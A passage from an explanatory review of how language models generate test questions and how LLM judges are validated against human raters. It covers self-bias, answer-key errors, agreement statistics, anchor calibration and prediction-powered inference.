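Part of the advantage probably came from repetitive text. In the less common languages, 22.3% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases over and over, as did 5.8% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. Models translated their own broken texts better than other models did. Choosing the 50 least repetitive texts out of 200 reduced the bias that came from writing the texts. For GPT-4.1, this bias was 0.20 places with those texts and 0.30 with the 50 most repetitive.

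Self-bias was much weaker when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara. Xu and colleagues also report near-zero self-bias for chatbot questions in English and Korean. This holds for Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1's self-bias was still about 0.2 places in both languages, almost the same as in Bemba, so using a common language does not guarantee a fair test.

A larger study found little sign that models generally do better on their own questions. For *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), models wrote 16,669 questions in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs. A panel of at least ten models then answered them. On the English computer science questions, GPT models were 2.6 percentage points more accurate on questions from their own family than on other questions, while Claude was 9.1 points less accurate on its own.

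These results may be compatible with the self-bias that Yuan and colleagues found. *BenchBench* removed about 11% of the questions before the comparison, including many that automatic checks had flagged for wrong keys or ambiguity. Wrong keys were the main source of self-bias in the earlier study. The comparison also doesn't adjust for difficulty. If Claude wrote harder questions than the other models, it would do worse on its own questions even if it had an advantage on them.

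The panel's answers were also used to calculate a discrimination value for each question, as students' answers would be. The average for each model's questions ranged from 0.19 to 0.30, and GPT-5 mini's questions had the highest. With about ten test takers, the value for any single question is very imprecise, so a low value is a poor reason to discard a question.

### From a document to a test

A model that writes questions from a source document should produce fewer wrong answer keys, because it can look up the answers. Majurski and Matuszek (2025), in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, divide a document into sections and have a model list the topics in each. For each topic, the model writes a question and an answer, and explains why the answer is right. Writing the explanation is meant to prevent mistakes, though it doesn't appear in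 the test.

Llama 4 Maverick rated the questions from 1 to 10. Questions from most generators averaged above 9.5 for answer correctness. In a separate trial, another model wrote questions from textbooks, and Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 of them by hand. They found 111 completely correct, an error rate of 7.5%. Only 104 were fully supported by the source text. In some of the others, the model had added correct facts that weren't in the book. The judge and the humans rated different questions, so this doesn't show that the judge was wrong, but a test with a score near 10 may still contain errors.

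Correct questions can also make a useless test if they are too easy. GPT-4.1 mini wrote long questions with so much detail that nearly every model got almost all of them right. Models' scores on its multiple-choice tests had a correlation of only 0.28 with their accuracy on human-written questions, compared with 0.82 for Llama 4 Maverick's tests. The judge rated clarity, support in the text, correctness and the explanation, but none of these criteria measured difficulty.

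### How people check the newer tests

*Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchHarness, a system that automates even more of the work. It takes a request such as "test whether a model can follow one speaker among several", finds suitable data and writes the questions. GPT-6.1-Sol built 16 tests of 200 questions each, then served as one of the two judges. Average scores on the four criteria were between 98.3 and 99.9 out of 100.

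These judges could give lower scores. When Xiong and colleagues removed the step that divides a request into separate skills, the score for testing the intended skill fell from 100 to 68.8 on one test. Two people also reviewed 50 questions from each test, checking whether each question used its source material and tested the right skill. Of the 800 questions, seven failed the first criterion and three failed the second. Both model judges gave most of these failures the lowest score, but ten cases are too few to estimate how many faults the judges miss.

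Human reviewers checked the answer keys of all 3,200 questions with help from GPT-6.1-Sol and found 98.2% of the questions correct. But a reviewer who isn't sure about a medical image may accept the model's explanation, and the model that wrote a wrong key is likely to generate an explanation that supports it. The figure would be more convincing if the reviewers had answered a sample of the questions before seeing the key.

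GPT-6.1-Sol also took the tests. It averaged 95.4% on the seven image tests, 3.5 points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the next best model. It may simply be better, but the reviewers found faults in 2.4% of those questions. If GPT-6.1-Sol's answers matched its own wrong answer keys, those errors could account for much of its lead.

For *BenchBench*, two people independently looked for fatal flaws in 150 questions. They agreed on 97.3% of the 146 questions that both completed, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.32. At least one of them found a fatal flaw in each of five questions, and the figures imply that both found a fatal flaw in only one of the five.

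Their ratings from 1 to 5 were even less useful. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to ceiling effects, this time among human raters. For ambiguity, alpha was −0.88, so far below zero that one rater may have read the scale backwards.

Strict checks can also leave a test too narrow. For *YourBench* (2025), which also generates questions from documents, 20 trained annotators judged 2,000 questions valid or invalid, with three people per question. o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, but its questions were the least varied. Qwen2.5 32B had the most varied questions, and 81% of them were valid. Choosing a generator by validity alone would produce a test that covered less of the material.

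People can also take the test themselves. *CxMP* (2026) tests whether models understand the meaning of grammatical constructions by asking which of two continuations fits a sentence. Three people from a group of 168 native English speakers answered each of 896 automatically generated items. The majority chose the expected answer on 96.65% of the items, and the other 30 items need another look. All three people gave the same answer on 83.59%.

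This avoids asking people for an opinion about quality, and a wrong answer key shows up as a disagreement with the majority. But it works only if ordinary people know the answers. Specialist subjects need experts, whose time is scarce. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about the foundations of early reading, therefore automates the drafting and the first quality check, and leaves the final review to experts. The experts then have fewer questions to review, but they can't recover a good question that the automatic check has rejected.

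## Checking a judge against human raters

To learn how many good questions an automatic check rejects, and how many bad ones it passes, people have to rate some of both. For exam questions, such a validation could go like this:

1. Draw one random sample from the questions the judge passed and another from those it rejected. Add some questions with planted flaws.
2. Have three or more people who know the subject and the students rate each question separately. They shouldn't see the judge's scores or know who wrote the question.
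3. For each criterion, measure how well the raters agree with one another.
4. For the same criteria, measure how well the judge agrees with the raters, and compare the two results.
5. Repeat the check after any change to the model or the prompt.

### Which questions to check

Suppose a teacher takes a shortcut by reading only questions that got a 5, and finds no flaws in 50 chosen at random. If 6% of the top-rated questions were flawed, the chance of drawing 50 sound ones would be 0.94⁵⁰, or about 4.5%. By the usual 95% standard, the teacher can rule out a flaw rate above about 6%, but not a lower one. A bank of 1,000 top-rated questions could still contain almost 60 flawed ones.

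As a rule of thumb, if a reader finds no flaws, the highest plausible flaw rate is 3 divided by the number of questions read. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 questions. The rule assumes that the reader notices every flaw. A teacher who reads 50 questions and misses half the flaws can only rule out rates above about 12%.

Reading only top-rated questions doesn't test the judge either, because the rejected questions may be just as good. But a sample that includes both kinds needs care. Suppose Judge B from the earlier 100-item example rates 1,000 questions, flags 250 and passes 750. Experts check 100 of the flagged questions and find 60 flawed, then check 150 of the passed questions and find 10 flawed. The judge flagged 60 of the 70 flawed questions in the sample, which looks like a sensitivity of 86%.

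That figure is too high, because the experts checked 40% of the flagged questions but only 20% of the passed ones. Scaling up to the whole set gives 150 flawed questions among the flagged and 50 among the passed, so the sensitivity is 150/200, or 75%.

Planting flaws in questions helps when real flaws are rare. If 5% of questions are flawed, a random sample of 200 contains only about ten flawed ones, too few to measure a judge's sensitivity well. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so researchers should report the results for each separately.

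### Who rates, and what they know

People's beliefs about a text's author can affect how they rate the text. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each read a description of a model and then work with one of six models. For two thirds of them, the description matched a stronger or weaker model than the one they got. Before using the model, people who had read a flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people who had read an unflattering one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed. These people rated a chatbot rather than single texts, but knowing that a famous model wrote an exam question could sway a rater in the same way.

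The study also includes a fairly careful validation of its judge, GPT-5. Participants had used the models to recreate an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms, and GPT-5 scored the results. Three members of the research team's lab then rated 54 submissions per task without knowing which model had helped, what the participant had read about it or how GPT-5 had scored the work. The researchers had set the sample size using a pilot of 18 submissions. One weakness is that GPT-5 was given the job advertisement when it scored the messages to the employer, but the human raters weren't.

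*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) reports a much more limited check. The study tested whether four models warn users that correlation doesn't prove causation when asked for academic analysis or business advice. Claude Opus 4.7 judged all 480 responses, including its own. Okumura, the only human rater, checked 50 of them without seeing the judge's scores. The two agreed on 90% of those, with a kappa of 0.786.

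All 50 responses were business advice by Claude Opus 4.7, so the check can't show whether the judge was equally strict with the other three models. It also can't show whether the judge was equally strict with academic answers, although the study's main result is the difference between academic and business answers. With only one human rater, we can't tell whether two people would agree more or less closely than 0.786. Okumura acknowledges that the sample was too narrow to validate all the scores.

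### Comparing the judge with a human rater

How well human raters agree with each other suggests how well a judge can be expected to agree with them. In the validation by Morabito and colleagues, the average rank correlation was 0.298 between two raters and 0.301 between GPT-5 and the raters. They conclude that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The two figures aren't equivalent, however. The researchers compared each rater with one other rater, but compared GPT-5 with the average of all three. An average contains less random error than a single rating, so anyone's scores will correlate better with it. If a fourth person agreed with the three raters as well as they agreed with each other, that person's correlation with their average would be roughly r × √(3 / (1 + 2r)), where r is the correlation between two raters. The table compares this estimate with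 GPT-5's result:

| Task | Two raters | Fourth rater and average (estimate) | GPT-5 and average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Message | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

GPT-5 did slightly better than a fourth rater would on images, which had a target picture for comparison, and about half as well on the other two tasks. With 54 submissions per task, these figures are imprecise, and the 0.17 for messages could plausibly be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.4. A simpler way to make the comparison fair is to leave out one rater at a time, then compare both that rater and the judge with the average of the remaining raters.

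The image result also shows that a judge's agreement with human ratings can exceed the agreement between two people, which Morabito and colleagues suggest is an upper limit. A judge with little random error can match the average of several people better than any one of them does.

Combining scores across criteria can hide as much as combining them across tasks. In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rate 101 public health messages on five criteria. The median total was 16 out of 25 for human experts and 18 or 19 for the models, so the models seem to score two or three points too high.

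The leniency varied greatly by criterion. All three models gave far higher ratings than the experts for how much a message would help against antibiotic resistance. But for the quality of the information, Claude and Gemini gave lower ratings than the experts, and ChatGPT's ratings didn't clearly differ from the experts'.

A judge's overall impression can also affect its scores for every criterion, which makes the separate scores less informative. Test researchers call this influence a *halo effect*. In an audit of essay scoring described below, rating each criterion in a separate prompt roughly halved the effect.

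### Choosing an agreement statistic

The right statistic depends on the kind of ratings and on what the researcher wants to detect:

| Ratings | Statistic | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or flawed, with a trusted reference | Sensitivity and specificity | Too few flawed items |
| Ordered grades from two raters | Weighted kappa | Low values when most grades are the same |
| Numeric scores | Intraclass correlation (ICC) | One version ignores leniency |
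| Several raters, with some ratings missing | Krippendorff's alpha | Low values when most ratings are the same |
| Nearly all ratings in one category | Gwet's coefficient | High values for a judge that finds nothing |

*Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. A common version scores each pair of ratings as 1 − (difference / largest possible difference)². On a scale of 1 to 5, a 5 and a 4 score 0.94, while a 5 and a 1 score 0. It then corrects for chance agreement, as ordinary kappa does.

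The ICC has a *consistency* version and an *absolute agreement* version. Suppose an expert gives three questions a 2, a 3 and a 4, and the judge gives them a 3, a 4 and a 5. The consistency version is a perfect 1, because the judge is always exactly one point higher. The absolute version is 0.67. Checking whether a judge is lenient requires the absolute version.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with numbers, ordered grades or unordered categories. It does not require every rater to rate every item, so it is practical when several experts divide a large set among themselves.

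*Gwet's coefficient* reduces kappa's prevalence effect by using a different estimate of chance agreement. For two categories, that estimate is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of items that the two raters flag. If nearly everything passes, q and the estimate are both small, so the coefficient stays high.

This is reasonable for two careful experts who rate a set of mostly good questions. It can be badly misleading for a judge. The table applies three statistics to the earlier example, in which Judge A passes all 100 questions and Judge B catches 15 of the 20 flawed ones:

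| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 80% | 85% |
| Kappa | 0 | 0.57 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.11 | 0.57 |
| Gwet's coefficient | 0.76 | 0.77 |

A judge that finds no flaws scores almost as well on Gwet's coefficient as one that finds three quarters of them. Di Pumpo and colleagues used the version for ordered grades to measure agreement among their experts, and the median was 0.62. That isn't comparable with a kappa of 0.62, and a reader would need the distribution of the ratings to interpret it. Studies that use ratings to decide whether to keep or discard questions should report sensitivity and specificity alongside any agreement coefficient.

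### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

Correlation doesn't show whether a judge is lenient or severe. To measure how much this matters, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen score 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national exam for school leavers, and 1,400 English student essays. Each model scored every essay three times, except for one that became unavailable before the English essays were scored.

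The Portuguese essays had human scores from 0 to 1,000. All 12 judges' scores correlated similarly with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient judge scored the essays 219 points higher on average than the strictest. The table shows four of the judges. The typical error is the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight.

| Judge | Average difference from human scores | Correlation | Typical error |
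|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 |

Anyone choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores would pick Claude Opus 4.6, even though the scores from Nova 2 Lite, a cheap model, were closer to the human ones. The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and little is known about the raters. They may have been too generous, in which case the strict judges were closer to the proper standard. The 219-point gap between the judges doesn't depend on whether the human scores were too high.

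The English essays allow a better comparison with human raters because two trained raters scored each one. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale on each of the four essay sets. The judges' averages differed by 15–33% of the scale, and every judge was stricter than the raters on every set.

Asking the same judge several times doesn't solve the problem, because most of the judges' scores were already stable after one or two attempts.

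### What anchor essays can repair

A simple remedy is to have people score a small set of *anchor* essays, calculate how far the judge's average is from theirs, and adjust all the judge's other scores by that amount. Sunkavalli tested this on Portuguese essays outside the anchor set. The judges' typical error averaged 191 points without anchors, 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. A method that also stretches or compresses the scale reduced the error to 154 with 100 anchors.

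Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen anchors, but a large error remains. The adjustment corrects for a judge's average severity but not for its disagreements with people about particular essays. Some of the remaining error may also come from the human scores, since there was only one set.

With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays and wrongly passed 1%. After an adjustment based on 100 anchors, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. It still made the wrong decision on 26% of the essays, down from 57%.

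A single adjustment works best if the judge is equally strict with weak and strong essays. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth of the Portuguese essays 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, since some essays are in the bottom fifth only because their human score was too low by chance. Sunkavalli therefore sorted the English essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges' scores with the other rater's. The judges still compressed the scale on two of the four sets, but not on a third, and on the fourth the pattern was reversed, so users would have to check for it on their own material.

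### When the model or the prompt changes

The audit included five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in all five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave scores 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 on average, and Sonnet 4.6 gave scores 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gave scores 125 points higher than Nova Lite. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 from one year to the next, its pupils' writing would seem to have become much worse.

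New anchor scores can fix this too. With 100 anchors for each version, the apparent decline of 133 points disappeared on average, though a single school could still be off by about 13 points either way.

One can detect such a change by having each new version score the same set of essays. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays would be enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, would take about 100 essays.

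For exam questions, the fixed set should include some that currently get middling scores. If all 20 already get a 5, a more lenient version of the judge will give them the same scores, and nobody will notice the change.

Rewording the instructions can also change how judges rank from lenient to strict. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the English scoring guide, the order changed considerably, though it stayed almost the same with the Portuguese guide. A correction worked out for one prompt may therefore fail with another, even if both describe the same standard.

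### Correcting the estimated flaw rate

The earlier correction for the share of sound items has an equivalent for flawed ones. The share that a judge flags includes both correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = flaw rate × sensitivity + (1 − flaw rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the flaw rate gives:

flaw rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Judge B flagged 25% of the 100 questions, which gives the correct flaw rate of 20%. For Judge A, the denominator is still 0.

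Statisticians call this denominator *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags sound items as often as flawed ones. Dividing by a small J magnifies any error in the numerator, so a weak judge can produce a correction that is right on average but too imprecise to use.

Even Judge B has this problem. Suppose researchers measure its error rates on the 100 labelled questions and then let it rate a very large new set, where it again flags 25%. The corrected flaw rate is 20%, with a 95% margin of about 11 percentage points either way. If the 100 labelled questions are a random sample of the new set, the experts' labels alone also give 20%, but with a margin of 8 points, so the researchers would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge.

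*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* calculates when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels would give without a judge, assuming that the judge can rate an unlimited number of items at almost no cost. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 89% when 20% of items are flawed, and above about 96% when only 5% are.

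None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, met this standard, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. A judge that meets the standard can help estimate an overall rate, but its verdict on any single question may still be wrong.

The number of labels matters too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives an example in which a judge passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and about 200 labelled answers are enough to make the 95% confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. It recommends labelling about ten correct and ten wrong answers first, then using the results to decide how many more of each to label.

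### A correction that made things worse

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting a judge's verdicts can make a comparison less accurate when the error rates used don't apply to the new items. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions, and Mistral Large judged their answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, and the 95% range included no values that would put it ahead.

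The judge was much better at assessing Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma, which is close to useless. Using separate error rates for the two models removed the false certainty, but the 95% range then ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

A judge from Gemma's own family gave a similar result, so the relationship between judge and author doesn't seem to be the main cause. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model whose text the judge assesses and publishing the results with margins of error. If J is low or differs a lot between models, researchers should weaken their claims instead of looking for a formula that gives a better answer.

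### Prediction-powered inference

A more robust method starts with the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. This is *prediction-powered inference*:

flaw rate = human flaw rate on the labelled items + λ × (judge's flagged share of the unlabelled items − judge's flagged share of the labelled items)

Suppose experts find flaws in 20% of 100 randomly chosen questions, and Judge B flags 25% of the same questions but 28% of 10,000 others. The 100 questions were then probably slightly better than average, so the estimate that 20% of all questions are flawed should go up.

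The weight λ determines how far the estimate moves. In PPI++, a refined version of the method, λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. For Judge B the best value is about 0.53, so the estimate is 20% + 0.53 × 3%, or 21.6%. Its margin of error is about 6.4 points, compared with 8 for the human labels alone. Matching that precision without the judge would take about 150 human labels, so Judge B saves the experts about 50.

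Judge A saves none, because it flags 0% of both the labelled questions and the others. The difference in brackets is therefore zero, and the estimate is the experts' 20%. The same is true of a judge that gives every question a 5, since its average is 5 on both sets. In these cases the method doesn't make the experts' estimate worse, whereas the correction formula gives no estimate.

Better judges can save more human labels, but Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of this kind can reduce the number of labels by more than half. This limit matters most for new models that are at least as good as the available judges.

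Prediction-powered inference also requires labelled items that are representative of the whole set. If researchers deliberately include extra flawed questions, the estimate will be wrong unless they weight the results. The correction formula avoids this problem if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. In the biology example, PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

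Both methods estimate totals, whereas *Trust or Escalate* (2025) addresses individual verdicts. It proposes measuring a judge's confidence in each verdict and accepting the verdict only when that confidence is high enough to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. The method is for pairwise comparisons, and people would still have to handle any cases it leaves undecided.

### When the human ratings are poor

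All of these methods treat human ratings as correct, which is sometimes hard to justify. The experts in medical education and medical imaging mentioned earlier barely agreed about the quality of questions. Averaging more raters reduces random disagreement, but the number needed can be impractical. Reaching a reliability of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 takes six raters if the reliability of one rater is 0.3, and 21 if it is 0.1.

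Human ratings can also have ceilings. In *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for high-myopia multiple-choice question generation* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), two ophthalmology experts rated 300 questions by five models, without knowing which model had written which. They scored the questions from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Of the 30 median scores, one for each model on each criterion, 28 were 5, although seven of the questions had a wrong answer key.

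The medians make the experts look less careful than they probably were. A median of 5 can hide any number of bad questions up to almost half the set. Seven questions got a 3 or less for overall usability: one by DeepSeek, three by Kimi K2.5 and three by Doubao. Those are exactly the numbers of wrong keys for each model, so the experts probably marked down the right questions. (The two results aren't fully independent, because the team used the same reference material and evaluation manual for both.)

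The experts also agreed well, with ICCs between 0.84 and 0.89. These ICCs measure consistency, so they wouldn't show whether one expert was stricter than the other. The bigger problem for validating a judge is that 86% of the questions got a 5 for usability. A judge that gave every question a 5 would match the experts 86% of the time and miss all seven wrong keys.

A similar study by an overlapping team was less reassuring. Qin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation*, also had two experts rate 300 questions by five models. Twelve answer keys were wrong, but only ten questions scored 3 or less for usability, so at least two questions with wrong keys must have counted as usable, either immediately or after minor changes.

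### Getting better human ratings

Narrower criteria can reveal differences that an overall rating hides. In the study by Qin and colleagues, all five models had a median of 5 for overall usability, and no two models clearly differed. For distractor quality, Doubao had a median of 3 and the others had 4. For clarity, DeepSeek and Doubao had medians of 4 and the other three had 5. A validation that used only overall usability would have been unlikely to show whether a judge could detect these differences.

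Training can help raters apply the criteria the same way. Both ophthalmology teams first had their experts discuss the standards using trial questions, which may be one reason those experts agreed much better than the medical educators did. Trained raters of the English essays also agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.77. None of these studies compared trained with untrained raters on the same material, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

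Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. Di Pumpo and colleagues point out that even complete agreement among experts wouldn't make their ratings objectively true. Experts can also disagree for good reasons. For example, one may care more about scientific completeness and another about whether the public will understand. In such cases, publishing each expert's ratings is more informative than publishing a single average, because readers can see whether the judge's ratings fall outside the range of reasonable opinion.

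Some criteria can be checked without relying on opinions. A textbook or a worked solution can settle whether an answer key is right, and records of students' answers show a question's difficulty and discrimination. A judge's ratings of difficulty should be checked against those records even if three experts agree with the judge, because the experts' ratings are also guesses. Expert ratings are most useful for matters that neither a textbook nor exam results can settle, such as whether a question suits a particular lesson.
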